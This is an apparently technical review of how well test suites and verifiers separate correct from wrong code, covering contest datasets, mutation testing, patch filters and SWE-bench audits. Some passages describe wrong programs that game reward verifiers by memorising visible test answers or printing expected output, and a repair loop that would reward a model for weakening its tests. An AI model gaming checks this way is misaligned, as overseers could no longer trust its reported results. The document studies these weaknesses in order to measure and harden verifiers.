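Contest platforms such as Codeforces and AtCoder run every submission on a set of tests and publish the verdict, which gives researchers a large pool of programs already labelled correct or wrong. The platforms mostly keep the tests private, so people who build datasets for language models have to write their own. They can find out how good their tests are by running them on the labelled submissions.

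Early work focused mainly on wrong programs that pass the tests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), which introduced DeepMind's system for solving contest problems, estimated that 30% to 60% of the programs that passed all the tests in existing datasets were wrong. For CodeContests, a new dataset with many more tests, it reported that the figure fell to 4%. This figure is a share of accepted programs, so it depends on the share of tested programs that are correct as well as on the tests. It also leaves out programs that give the right answers too slowly. According to *HARDTESTGEN*, 46% of the programs that passed the CodeContests tests were too slow and would have failed the original human-written tests.

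The extra tests in CodeContests came from mutation, or random changes to existing test inputs. Their expected outputs are answers on which 30 accepted solutions agreed. This method produces tests with little effort, but some of them reject correct code. Brown and colleagues ran the tests on solutions that the dataset labels correct. For 35 of the 122 test-set problems with Python solutions, the tests rejected at least one of those solutions.

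The wrongful rejections had two causes. Some problems allow several correct outputs for the same input, but the tests accept only one. In other cases, the mutation had created an input that the problem forbids, such as a zero where the description promises a positive integer. A correct program can do anything on such an input, so correct programs differ in how they handle it. At least one wrongful rejection occurred in 35 of the 122 problems (29%). This share would rise if each problem had more solutions to try, and it is not a false rejection rate.

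Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, measured the rates themselves on a far larger pool of submissions. For each problem, they sampled up to 100 submissions that the platforms had accepted and up to 100 they had rejected, and kept only problems with at least ten of each. This left 10,166 problems and 1.72 million submissions. Judging them took more than 300 million program runs.

For more than 4,000 problems, nearly two in five, the original CodeContests tests accepted at most 10% of the correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of the wrong ones. Youden's index *J* for each of these problems lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so the tests' verdicts give almost no information about whether a program is correct. Someone who checked only wrong programs would have rated these tests among the best in the dataset.

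The causes were the same as those Brown and colleagues had found. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests used inputs that the problem allows. One invalid input is enough to make a suite reject a correct program, and each problem had about 100 tests.

Wang and colleagues replaced the tests using three programs per problem, all written by a language model:

- A generator produces inputs of different sizes and types, including awkward cases. A known correct solution then supplies the expected outputs.
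- A validator checks each input against the limits in the problem statement and reports which one it breaks, so that the model can repair the generator.
- An output judge decides whether an answer is acceptable when several are. If the task is to order jobs so that each comes after the jobs it depends on, it checks the order instead of comparing it with a stored answer.

The smallest version of CodeContests+ had a quarter as many tests per problem as the original CodeContests, but over 80% more problems that met the researchers' thresholds for both accepting correct submissions and rejecting wrong ones. The largest version had almost twice as many such problems as the original.

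The validators are a weak point, because nothing in the process automatically detects a limit that the model overlooked. *CodeHacker* describes two validator mistakes in CodeContests+. One validator rejected a legal input value of 0, so no test could include it. Another allowed about 2 million friendships in a social network, although the problem statement sets a maximum of 100,000, so a correct program written for the smaller number could exceed the time limit.

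### Accepting correct code and rejecting wrong code

A program passes a suite only if it passes every test, so adding a test can turn acceptances into rejections but never the reverse. Each added test can catch more wrong programs but also risks rejecting more correct ones.

*CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on about 11 million submissions. The last column of the table below is the multiplier from the previous section, (1 − *r*)/*a*, calculated from the paper's averages. It is the factor by which a filter improves the ratio of correct to wrong programs.

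| Test suite | Correct code accepted | Wrong code rejected | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 85.2% | 81.5% | 4.6 |
| CodeContests+, about 25 tests per problem | 85.7% | 86.0% | 6.1 |
| CodeContests+, about 97 tests per problem | 83.8% | 89.4% | 7.9 |
| HardTests | 68.1% | 89.2% | 6.3 |
| CodeContests-O, first draft | 86.0% | 89.4% | 8.1 |
| CodeContests-O, after three revisions | 89.4% | 90.9% | 9.8 |

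Increasing the number of tests in CodeContests+ from 25 to 97 caught another 3.3% of the wrong programs but also rejected another 1.8% of the correct ones. This is worthwhile for a filter, because the multiplier rises from 6.1 to 7.9.

CodeContests-O accepted more correct programs and rejected more wrong ones by revising its tests instead of only adding to them. GPT-5 writes a program that generates tests, and the researchers run those tests on submissions known to be correct or wrong. They show the model which correct submissions failed and which wrong ones passed, and it revises the generator. The process stops when the tests accept 95% of the correct submissions and reject 90% of the wrong ones, or after three revisions.

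The researchers appear to have used the same submissions for feedback and for the final measurement, so the gains from revision may come partly from fitting the tests to those programs. Holding back half of the submissions for the final measurement would have shown whether they did. The first draft of the tests doesn't have this problem, and it already matched the largest version of CodeContests+ at rejecting wrong code while accepting 2.2 percentage points more of the correct code. However, it also used a newer model, which may explain some of its advantage over CodeContests+.

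### How HardTests builds its tests

The low figure for HardTests in that table is surprising because the dataset's makers got a very different result. HardTests covers 26,600 contest problems. *HARDTESTGEN* describes how its tests are made. GPT-4o writes the programs used in the process, at an average cost of $0.23 per problem.

1. The model writes ten small inputs directly, imitating the examples in the problem statement.
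2. It writes a program that produces random inputs within the stated limits, and the pipeline runs it 20 times. If the answers fall into categories, such as "Yes" and "No", it instead writes one program per category, and each runs ten times. Otherwise nearly all the random inputs might have the same answer.
3. It describes several flawed solutions, such as a brute-force search, and thinks of situations in which they would fail or run too long. For each situation it writes a program that produces such inputs, and the pipeline runs each program ten times.
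4. It writes a validator, which discards inputs that break the problem's rules.
5. The pipeline runs up to eight human solutions on the remaining inputs and looks for two that agree on more than 90% of them. Their shared outputs become the expected answers.
6. For the quarter of problems where comparing text isn't enough, the model also writes an output judge.

The third step targets mistakes that random inputs rarely reveal. Suppose a problem gives a tree, a branching network with a root, and asks for the sum of the distances from all nodes to the root. A naive program walks from each node to the root separately. A random tree with 100,000 nodes is a few dozen levels deep, so the naive program finishes in a few million steps. If the tree is a single long chain, the program needs about 5 billion steps.

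To evaluate the tests, the researchers had three models each write ten programs per problem for 1,253 problems and obtained the correct verdicts from official tests or from the platform itself. They did the same with human submissions to 800 Codeforces problems. The table compares HardTests with TACO, an earlier dataset whose test inputs a language model wrote directly. Each cell gives precision, then the share of correct programs accepted, both in percent. The model-written programs in the table come from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the weakest of the three models.

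| Difficulty | Model's programs, TACO | Model's programs, HardTests | Human programs, TACO | Human programs, HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 96 / 80 | 95 / 98 | 96 / 89 | 93 / 94 |
| 2 | 76 / 81 | 95 / 98 | 91 / 82 | 85 / 95 |
| 3 | 54 / 65 | 71 / 75 | 76 / 79 | 74 / 94 |
| 4 and above | 18 / 90 | 56 / 95 | 62 / 74 | 64 / 89 |
| Average | 61 / 79 | 79 / 92 | 81 / 81 | 79 / 93 |

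Precision falls as problems get harder, largely because the model solves fewer of them. On the hardest problems, the same HardTests suites had a precision of 56% for this model and 82% for GPT-4o.

Comparing two suites on the same programs removes the effect of the base rate. On the hardest problems, the figures imply that for every 100 correct programs in the pool, TACO accepted 90, along with about 415 wrong ones, while HardTests accepted 95, along with about 75 wrong ones. The difference is large, though the exact numbers are uncertain because such a weak model probably wrote few correct programs for these problems.

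Most of the improvement came from the generator programs. With only the ten inputs the model wrote directly, average precision was 42%. Adding random or category-based inputs raised it to 65%, and adding the inputs aimed at flawed solutions raised it to 79%. Together, these additions lowered the share of correct programs accepted by less than one percentage point.

HardTests' advantage disappears on human programs, where TACO's average precision is slightly higher. At difficulty 2, HardTests accepted about twice as many wrong human programs as TACO. TACO was also stricter with correct programs, rejecting 18% of them. The researchers attribute the difference between human and model programs to HardTests being especially good at catching slow programs, which models write more often. Slowness accounted for 30% of the models' wrong programs and 15% of the human ones.

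### The same suite, measured three times

HardTests accepted 93% of correct human programs when its makers measured it and 68% when Cai and colleagues did. *CodeHacker* reports another measurement, on 1,000 problems where comparing text is enough and 1,000 that need an output judge.

| Share of correct programs accepted | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|
| *HARDTESTGEN*, human programs | 86% | 93% |
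| Cai and colleagues | 85% | 68% |
| *CodeHacker*, text comparison | 99% | 98% |
| *CodeHacker*, output judge | 85% | 87% |

Wang and colleagues didn't report an average acceptance rate for correct submissions on CodeContests, but it can't have exceeded about 65%, because about 4,000 of their 10,166 problems accepted no more than a tenth of the correct submissions.

Differences in method explain some of the disagreement. *CodeHacker* deleted invalid inputs from every suite before measuring it and used its own repaired output judges. These changes fixed the two faults that Brown and colleagues identified in CodeContests, so its figures don't reflect them. Cai and colleagues dropped any "correct" submission that failed the public example tests, which removed some programs that would also have failed the full suite. Neither difference explains why HardTests did so badly in their measurement.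 The choice of problems, the version of the dataset or the output comparison may have contributed.

These rates therefore measure the whole testing setup, including how it compares outputs and which submissions it leaves out. A team can learn little about its own pipeline from a published false rejection rate for "CodeContests" unless it runs the tests the same way.

### Errors that models make and errors that people make

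The results for HardTests suggest that a test suite can be good at catching mistakes from one source but mediocre at catching those from another. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* using TCGBench, a collection of 1,840 recent contest problems with an average of 37 wrong human submissions each. Unlike mutants, these submissions contain mistakes that contestants actually made.

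They found that suites built mainly from model output missed far more bugs in human code than in model code. When they mapped which tests each wrong program failed, the models' errors clustered tightly, while the human errors were widely scattered. They explain that a model tends to write tests for the mistakes it would make itself, so its tests cover those well but neglect others, such as letting numbers grow too large for the computer's integer format.

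A related problem appears when a model writes both the inputs and the expected outputs. When the researchers had models write 50 such tests per problem, many of the tests were wrong, and the rest often caught less than 60% of the incorrect human submissions. The models' own solutions passed these tests easily but did much worse on AtCoder's official tests. If a model misunderstands a problem, it can make the same mistake in its solution and its tests, so the solution passes.

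Tests generated with a model's help also missed errors in model-written code, so the problem affects people who filter only AI-written code. The researchers took model-written solutions that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a widely used benchmark, and submitted them to the contest site LeetCode. The site rejected 20% of them on medium problems and 40% on hard ones.

More tests of the same kind don't solve this. If one test catches a given wrong program with probability *p*, and the correlation between tests is ρ, then even an unlimited number of them catches it with a probability of only about

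1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/ρ)

As with the clustered checker errors in the previous section, correlated tests are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. If each test has a 10% chance of catching an incorrect program (*p*) and the correlation between tests (ρ) is 0.05, thousands of tests catch the program about 88% of the time, as often as 20 independent tests would. Detection by random inputs levelled off in roughly this way on TCGBench.

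Ma and colleagues got further by showing the model correct and wrong human submissions and asking it to write tests around the differences. The resulting suites caught 90.6% of the wrong submissions, but they caught every known wrong submission on only 32.6% of the problems. If misses fell at random, a suite with that catch rate would catch all 37 wrong submissions to a problem only about 3% of the time. The misses are therefore concentrated in some problems, where a filter would be much weaker than its average suggests.

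### When the test is right and the label is wrong

All of these measurements treat the platform's verdict as the truth, but that verdict also comes from a test suite, which can accept a buggy program. When another suite catches the bug, its correct rejection counts as a false one and inflates its measured false rejection rate.

*CodeHacker* is a system that tries to break individual programs, as Codeforces contestants do when they "hack" each other's submissions. A language model reads a submission, runs small experiments on it and writes an input meant to make it fail. The attack counts only if the input follows the problem's rules and a trusted solution handles it correctly. Before attacking any program, the system checks whether its validator rejects illegal inputs and accepts legal but unusual ones. It tests the output judge in the same way.

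The researchers added these attacks to the CodeContests+ tests. On problems that need only text comparison, the share of wrong submissions rejected rose from 85.7% to 96.3%. Part of that rise was guaranteed, because the attacks targeted wrong submissions that the old tests had missed. The share of "correct" submissions accepted fell from 96.0% to 95.9%. The researchers took this as evidence that the new tests had exposed hidden bugs in accepted programs, which is plausible, but they didn't examine the newly rejected programs individually. Experts checked 600 of the attacks and found them all valid, but those attacks targeted submissions already known to be wrong.

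The stronger evidence comes from *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, an August 2026 study in which the researchers checked each finding individually. They took 20,375 C++ submissions that AtCoder had accepted for 106 problems. They asked a coding agent, a language model that can run programs and revise its work, to write up to 50 difficult test inputs. The agent saw only the problem statement and one correct solution, not the submissions or AtCoder's own tests. The expected answer for each input came from a vote among eight accepted solutions.

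OpenAI's Codex agent produced tests that 729 accepted submissions consistently failed. The researchers withdrew 140 of these findings. In 125 cases, nearly all on the one problem described earlier, a wider vote among accepted submissions went against the eight reference solutions, and in the other 15 the answers differed only by rounding. The remaining 589 submissions, 2.9% of the sample, had real bugs. Most gave a wrong answer and 44 crashed. They came from 74 of the 106 problems, so a few careless problem setters can't account for them. Adding the findings of four other agents brought the total to 906, or 4.4% of the sample.

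To check these results, the researchers had a model write fresh solutions to the problems without seeing the disputed answers, and none of these solutions contradicted the expected answers behind the 589 findings. One of the researchers also examined a sample of 203 from the larger set by hand and overturned none. The 4.4% figure is a minimum for the submissions tested. It isn't an estimate for AtCoder as a whole, because the study covers only the first 200 accepted submissions to each problem.

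Using the agents' tests and the official tests together would catch more bugs than using either alone. Excluding timeouts, the official tests caught 93.6% of the bugs in submissions that AtCoder had rejected, the five agents' suites caught between 91.9% and 93.2%, and random inputs caught 82.7%. Codex's tests missed 1,136 wrong submissions that the official tests caught.

Label errors of this size matter when false rejection rates are low. A perfect suite, scored against AtCoder's labels on this sample, would appear to reject at least 4.4% of correct programs. The CodeContests+ suite with CodeHacker's attacks rejected about 4% of "correct" submissions. Those submissions came from Codeforces, whose labels may be more or less accurate than AtCoder's, but wrong labels could account for much of that 4%. Wrong labels couldn't explain the 4,000 CodeContests problems whose tests rejected nearly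 every accepted submission.

When a new test and an old label disagree, either may be wrong. The agents often produced inputs that the problem forbids, and the validators removed 1,094 accepted submissions that had failed only on such inputs, leaving 906. An auditor who skipped that step would have reported more false bugs than real ones. When the researchers repeated the vote with a single reference solution, they recovered only 92.5% of the 589 bugs, while with three they recovered all of them. Where the references themselves were in dispute, the researchers used slow brute-force programs, which are easier to get right.

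Wrong labels matter more when tests are repaired automatically. The revision loop in CodeContests-O treats every rejection of an accepted submission as a fault in the tests. As *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* points out, the loop therefore tries to remove a test that correctly exposes a hidden bug. The target of accepting 95% of "correct" programs leaves some room for wrong labels. A target of 99% would reward the model for weakening its tests until the buggy submissions passed.

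## Testing checkers on deliberately wrong programs

Contest platforms supply millions of wrong programs, but most software projects have only one reference solution per task and no archive of failed attempts. To measure false acceptances on these projects, researchers have to produce wrong programs themselves, usually by deliberately breaking the reference solution.

### One function and two mutants

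This function returns the larger of two whole numbers:

```python
def larger(a, b):
    if a > b: return a
    return b
```

Mutation testing makes small changes to a function and runs the tests on each altered copy, or mutant. For example, a function might find the larger of two numbers by returning `a` if `a > b` and `b` otherwise. Changing `>` to `<` makes it return the smaller number. Changing `>` to `>=` doesn't affect its behavior, because the two versions take different paths only when `a` equals `b`, and then both return the same value.

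If the only test is `assert larger(2, 2) == 2`, both mutants pass. The `<` mutant exposes a gap in the test, which runs the comparison but can't detect that it is backwards. Adding `assert larger(3, 1) == 3` kills that mutant. No fair test can kill the `>=` mutant, because it behaves the same as the original. Programmers call this an equivalent mutant. It is a correct candidate, so a checker that rejects it has made a false rejection.

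### What a mutation score predicts

The mutation score is the share of mutants that a suite kills. *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants* (2018) explains that equivalent mutants have to be removed from the count first. The two tests for `larger` score 100% if the `>=` mutant is left out and 50% if it stays in. No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so a person or a model has to judge which mutants are equivalent. Mutants in code that the tests never run also affect the score. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), the same tests score 26% with these mutants included and 41% without them.

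Once equivalent mutants are removed, the mutation score is 1 minus the false acceptance rate on mutants. Users want to know the false acceptance rate on mistakes that programmers and models actually make, and the evidence that the first rate predicts the second is mixed.

Some evidence supports testing with mutants. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) analysed almost 15 million mutants along with past fixes of serious bugs, and concluded that mutation testing would have reported a surviving mutant on the changes that introduced those bugs. Earlier comparisons, summarized in *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018), found that carefully selected mutants give a good indication of how many real faults a test suite will catch, whereas faults planted by hand made suites look worse than they were.

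A larger test suite tends to kill more mutants and catch more bugs, so the two can rise together even if the mutants add no information. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* cites a large study that found a weak correlation between mutants killed and bugs caught after controlling for suite size.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) found only weak correlations between mutation score and real-bug detection across individual suites written by language models, and even weaker ones among suites by the same model. Averaging each model's results gave a correlation of 0.70 for suites of three tests. A mutation score may therefore help in choosing which model should write the tests, but it does little to predict whether a particular suite will catch real bugs.

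One likely reason is that classical mutants change a single operator or value, while real mistakes are often omissions. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) describes a Django task in which the developers changed how one function formats text and updated a second function that reads that text. An AI agent changed only the first function, and its patch passed because the tests never called the second.

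### Tests derived from a reference patch

Researchers in program repair faced the same shortage of programs known to be wrong before language models wrote patches. They had plenty of suspicious patches from repair tools but no strong tests to judge them, so they generated inputs on which a candidate might behave differently from the developer's patch. Wu and colleagues report that an early tool, DiffTGen, found a test revealing such a difference for 39 of 79 suspect patches. The search was inconclusive for the other 40.

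The evaluation of a later method, RGT (random testing with ground truth), is more informative because it also included correct patches. RGT caught 274 of 381 patches labelled as overfitting, or 72%. It also flagged 16 of the 257 patches labelled correct, an apparent false rejection rate of 6.2%. The researchers examined all 16 and found that ten were actually wrong, so the rate was closer to 6 of 247 correct patches, or 2.4%. The six false alarms came from generated inputs that the program was never meant to handle and from quirks of the reference patch.

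PATCH-SIM works without a reference patch. It is based on the assumption that a correct patch changes the program's execution little on tests that already passed and more on tests that failed. On one set of generated patches, it rejected 62 of the 110 wrong ones and none of the 29 correct ones. With only 29 correct patches, the true false rejection rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three. On 194 patches written by developers, it rejected 16, or 8.2%.

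Errors of that size can make a filter do more harm than good. Wu and colleagues report that, across ten repair tools, the top-ranked patch was correct in 176 cases without a filter and in 127 after filtering with PATCH-SIM. A newer filter, PRISM, raised the number from 176 to 185 by removing wrong patches that had ranked above correct ones. Opad, which checks only for crashes and memory errors, rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches, but adding it to a repair tool led to only one more correctly fixed bug.

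### Wrong patches built to pass

Mutants written by a language model can imitate plausible mistakes better than mutants made by changing an operator. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used such mutants to strengthen the tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The process had two stages, both using GPT-5.

In the first stage, the model reads the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests, and writes more tests. It then reviews them for requirements that only the reference patch would meet, such as the exact wording of an error message, and adds tests for any nearby lines of code that no test runs yet.

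In the second stage, the model writes up to two patches per task that are meant to pass the original tests while getting something wrong. Three model judges vote on whether each patch is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves the same as the reference. The strengthened test suite then runs on the patch. If a wrong patch passes, the model writes a test to reject it, and if an equivalent patch fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

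One of these mutants concerns a data format in which "NO", in any capitalization, marks a missing value. The mutant recognizes "NO" and "no" but not "No", and the existing tests had used only the first two. Another mutant came with an explanation of the subtle bug it supposedly contained, but its code differed from the reference patch only by a missing comment. The judges have to catch mutants like this, which contain no bug, and on a sample of 100 mutants they agreed with human annotators 98% of the time.

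The researchers ran the finished tests on 11,041 patches that the 30 leading agents had submitted and that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. UTBoost, an earlier attempt to add model-written tests to the benchmark, had rejected 105 of the same patches, on 10 tasks. The attack stage raised the number of tasks on which the tests rejected at least one patch from 198 to 251.

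Before reporting these results, Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand. In 53 of them, new tests required behavior specific to the reference patch. In one, the test framework pytest crashed when it tried to display certain values. The developers' fix displays them safely and happens to shorten them to 42 characters. The issue doesn't mention length, and the display function's default is 240, but a new test required at most 42. That test had passed the model's review, which was meant to catch such details.

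The researchers revised or removed the faulty tests in those 53 tasks, and the 2,184 rejections come from the corrected suite. Excluding the 53 tasks leaves 1,683 rejections. The corrected tests still reject at least one patch in 45 of the 53 tasks (85%), compared with 206 of the other 447 (46%). The 53 tasks may be easy to get wrong, or some of the corrected tests may still be too demanding.

Yu and colleagues describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu and colleagues point out that this figure is the share of tasks with a faulty new test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject, which nobody has measured for this suite. The researchers sorted 100 rejected patches by type of mistake and found mostly faulty logic (47) and incomplete fixes (35). Every category they report is a kind of error, so the sample can't be used to estimate how many rejected patches were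 correct.

At least one of the paper's main examples is debatable. In it, 25 patches to Django's database code fail if the password is a number instead of text. The issue, as the paper summarizes it, is a request to pass the password in a different way, with no mention of numeric passwords.

### Checking every added test in both directions

An added test improves a filter's output only if, among the programs that currently pass, it rejects a larger share of the wrong ones than of the correct ones. Checking this requires both kinds of program, so the design rule is to run every added test on a wrong program that it should reject and on correct programs that it should accept.

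Li and colleagues build the rule into their system, PROBE. It makes variants of the reference patch and runs the original tests on them. In 77% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, at least one altered variant passed. A model then writes tests aimed at the survivors, and PROBE keeps a test only if it meets three conditions:

- The reference patch passes it.
- At least one surviving variant fails it.
- It still passes after the system rewrites the code without changing its behaviour, and a model finds no undue dependence on the reference.

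PROBE kept 1,014 tests for 211 tasks. These tests lowered the scores of the ten leading agents by 4.2% to 9.0%, less than the average drop of 14.6 percentage points that Yu and colleagues found for 30 agents. PROBE's stricter criteria for accepting tests may explain part of the difference, though it also added tests to fewer tasks.

Testing whether a checker accepts correct programs requires correct patches from other authors, because rewritten copies of the reference are a limited substitute. Rewritten copies can catch a test that depends on how the code is organized, for example one that requires a particular helper function. They can't catch the 42-character test, because any rewrite that preserves behaviour also preserves the 42-character limit. A valid patch that displays 240 characters behaves differently from the reference, so a system that treated every difference as a bug would write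 a test to reject it. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling their judges to discard mutants that change a value the issue never specified.

### Suites scored on correct and wrong patches

*SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides correct and incorrect patches for 619 tasks from three repository benchmarks. The team collected attempts by many coding agents and labelled each one by running the benchmarks' official tests. Removing near-duplicates within each group left 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches, or about 45 and 89 per task. For one bug in the database Redis, two of the correct patches edit different files in different parts of the project.

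A coding agent then reads the issue and writes a test suite. The researchers run that suite on the original code, the reference patch and every patch in the pool. The table gives the results for five agents, in percent.

| Model that wrote the tests | Fails on the buggy code and passes on the reference | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Tasks with every verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
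| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3 | 50.2 | 88.6 | 9.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1 | 62.2 | 83.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2 | 66.8 | 85.9 | 7.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1 | 40.6 | 80.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 76.5 | 74.1 | 5.5 |

Testing only on wrong patches would rank GPT-5.6 Sol's suites first, but they accept only half of the correct patches. Opus 5's suites reject nearly as many wrong patches and accept a third more of the correct ones, so they would usually make the better filter. On the DeepSWE tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's suites reject 97% of wrong patches but accept only 34% of correct ones.

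The last column is a strict measure. A suite with an independent 1% chance of misjudging each patch would judge all 134 or so correctly on only about a quarter of tasks. The values therefore depend on the size of the pool, and the low ones don't mean that nine suites in ten are useless. The researchers also removed tasks that most agents found easy, so results would probably be better on typical issues.

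### A faulty verifier and a strict one

Wrong candidates can also test the software around the tests, which extracts an answer, runs it and decides what counts as a pass. Fuzzing means feeding a program many awkward generated inputs to see what breaks. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (June 2026), Ray fuzzed verifiers of the kind used to reward models in training. Each verifier had a deliberately faulty version and a strict one.

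The faulty code verifier ran only the tests that the model could see and accepted a program that merely printed the expected answer. Ray gave it wrong solutions to simple tasks such as reversing a string. Some returned memorized answers to the visible tests, some never finished, and some used the wrong function name. Over ten runs of 100 programs, the faulty version accepted 55.7% on average and the strict version accepted none. Two changes made up most of the repair. Ignoring printed text cut acceptances from 55 in 100 to 26, and then adding hidden tests cut them to zero.

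However, all 100 programs in each run were wrong, so a verifier that rejected everything would have matched the strict version's score. Ray also ran a smaller study with 16 wrong programs and 4 correct ones. The faulty verifier accepted all 20. The strict one judged all 20 correctly, but four correct programs are too few to rule out a false rejection rate as high as 53%.

A similar problem arose when Ray tried jsonschema, an existing tool that checks the format of structured data. It couldn't parse any of the 80 wrong answers, so the fact that it accepted none of them doesn't show that it can detect errors.

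The 55.7% rate also depends partly on how the wrong programs were made. When Ray further mutated the cases that had fooled the faulty verifier, the share of cases that fooled it rose from 53% to 100% in one round, even though the verifier hadn't changed. Similarly, mutants that a model writes specifically to evade a test suite are good at finding gaps, but the share that passes doesn't estimate how often ordinary mistakes would pass.

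### Solutions of graded correctness

The tests described so far treat every program as either right or wrong, but some users need a finer distinction, for example to choose the best of several attempts when none may be perfect. In *Scoring Verifiers*, Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for solutions to HumanEval and the Mostly Basic Programming Problems, including some that were "somewhat incorrect", and suggested mistakes such as ignoring the last item of a list. They graded each solution by the share of an extended test suite that it passed, then chose about five per problem, ranging from fully correct to almost entirely wrong.

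They compared two ways of ranking these solutions. In the first, a model writes ten tests and counts how many each solution passes. In the second, a reward model, which is trained to score the quality of answers, rates the code without running it. The table shows the percentage of the time each method put the best solution first and the worst one last.

| Ranking method | HumanEval, best first | HumanEval, worst last | Mostly Basic, best first | Mostly Basic, worst last |
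|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests by o3-mini | 88 | 84 | 80 | 80 |
| Tests by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 79 | 81 | 69 | 74 |
| AceCodeRM-32B (reward model) | 77 | 54 | 75 | 39 |
| Nemotron4-340B (reward model) | 76 | 59 | 75 | 46 |

The reward models roughly matched Qwen's tests at finding the best solution but were much worse at finding the worst. These models are old now, and their ranking matters less than two findings about how to write tests. First, more tests helped the stronger model most. Going from 5 to 25 tests raised DeepSeek-R1's success at finding the best HumanEval solution from 78% to 92%, while Qwen's rose from 78% to 82%. Second, every model wrote clearly worse tests when the prompt included a solution to be tested, even with a warning that it might be wrong. A model that writes tests for a filter should therefore not see the candidate solution before writing them.

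Because the solutions' test scores are spread out, the runner-up usually fails roughly a fifth or a quarter of the tests. The design therefore rarely tests checkers on wrong programs that fail only one rare case in a thousand, which are harder to tell from correct ones and most likely to reach a user. Ranking solutions correctly also doesn't show how often a checker would accept wrong programs or reject correct ones, since a filter needs a threshold as well as an order.

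### Whether this only moves the problem to the labels

Testing a checker on both correct and wrong programs requires labels saying which are which, and those labels come from another checker. Lu and colleagues take them from official tests, Ficek and colleagues from an extended test suite, and Yu and colleagues from a vote among models. A sceptic can object that the method still measures agreement with a fallible checker, only a different one.

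Lu and colleagues examine a test suite that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for an issue in the web server Caddy about listening on several network addresses. The suite doesn't check the order of the addresses, so it accepts a patch that the official tests reject. It also requires an error when the list is empty, so it rejects a patch that the official tests accept. The issue specifies neither behaviour. Rejecting the second patch is therefore unfair, but accepting the first is arguably fairer than the official label, even though a suite that copied the official tests' arbitrary requirements would score better.

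Ray's study of mathematics checkers raises the same difficulty. An open-source checker accepted 10 of 60 answers labelled wrong. All 10 gave the right value in a sentence but lacked the marked final answer that Ray's format required. The checker was wrong to accept them only if the task itself required that format.

Human reviewers can't always settle whether a patch is correct either. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers judged 189 repair patches, with five developers reviewing each patch. The five disagreed on 71 patches. Wu and colleagues also describe PatchDiff, which compared 877 passing patches for SWE-bench Verified with the original developers' fixes and found suspicious differences in 260. Its researchers inspected 77 of those and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. Between 29% and 95% of the inspected patches were therefore wrong, depending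 on how many of the uncertain ones were incorrect.

The method is still usable despite this objection, because one can calculate how many labels would have to be wrong to explain a result. GPT-5.6 Sol's suites failed to accept 49.8% of the patches labelled correct. Suppose that a fifth of those patches were wrong, about the share that Yu and colleagues found on a different benchmark, and that the suites caught them as often as other wrong patches. By the formula for bad labels in the first section, the suites would still fail to accept about 40% of the truly correct patches. Bad labels alone would explain the whole 49.8% only if 56% of the patches labelled correct were wrong. Some of the failures may be runs that produced no verdict, which is a fault in the suite but not a wrongful rejection.

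As with the AtCoder submissions, label errors matter most when the measured error is small. They account for ten of the 16 apparent false rejections in the RGT study. The researchers found this by inspecting only those 16 of the 257 patches, each of which came with an input on which the candidate and the reference differed. Two-way testing thus narrows a general doubt about the labels to a few specific disputes. When the specification settles a dispute, someone can correct the label or the test. A test of behaviour that the specification doesn't define, such as the order of Caddy's addresses, should be removed, because no verdict on that behaviour can be right.

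## Audits of the tests in repository benchmarks

As the Caddy example shows, a project's own tests can require something the issue doesn't specify. SWE-bench and its successors use tests of this kind to grade AI-written patches, and several groups have audited those tests. Their headline figures for unfair rejection range from 3.7% to 59.4%, mostly because each group counted something different.

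### The tasks that o3 kept failing

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and keeping 500 that seemed sound. By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether limits in the models or flaws in the tasks explained the slowdown. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes OpenAI's audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

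The engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests are too strict. They enforce details of the developers' own implementation, so many correct patches fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests check extra functionality that the task description doesn't mention.
- The other 5.1% have assorted flaws.

One of the overly strict tests comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user asked for its diagram generator to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix adds a function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by name. A patch that does the same job with a differently named function fails with an import error before any test runs.

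A task from the mathematics library SymPy illustrates the 18.8%. The developers fixed three reported bugs in one pull request. The benchmark gives the model only one of the three bug reports, but the tests cover all three bugs.

Both kinds of test are overspecified in this report's sense, and together they affect 54.3% of the audited tasks. OpenAI's summary attributes the full 59.4% to tests that reject correct submissions, but its breakdown doesn't quite support that.

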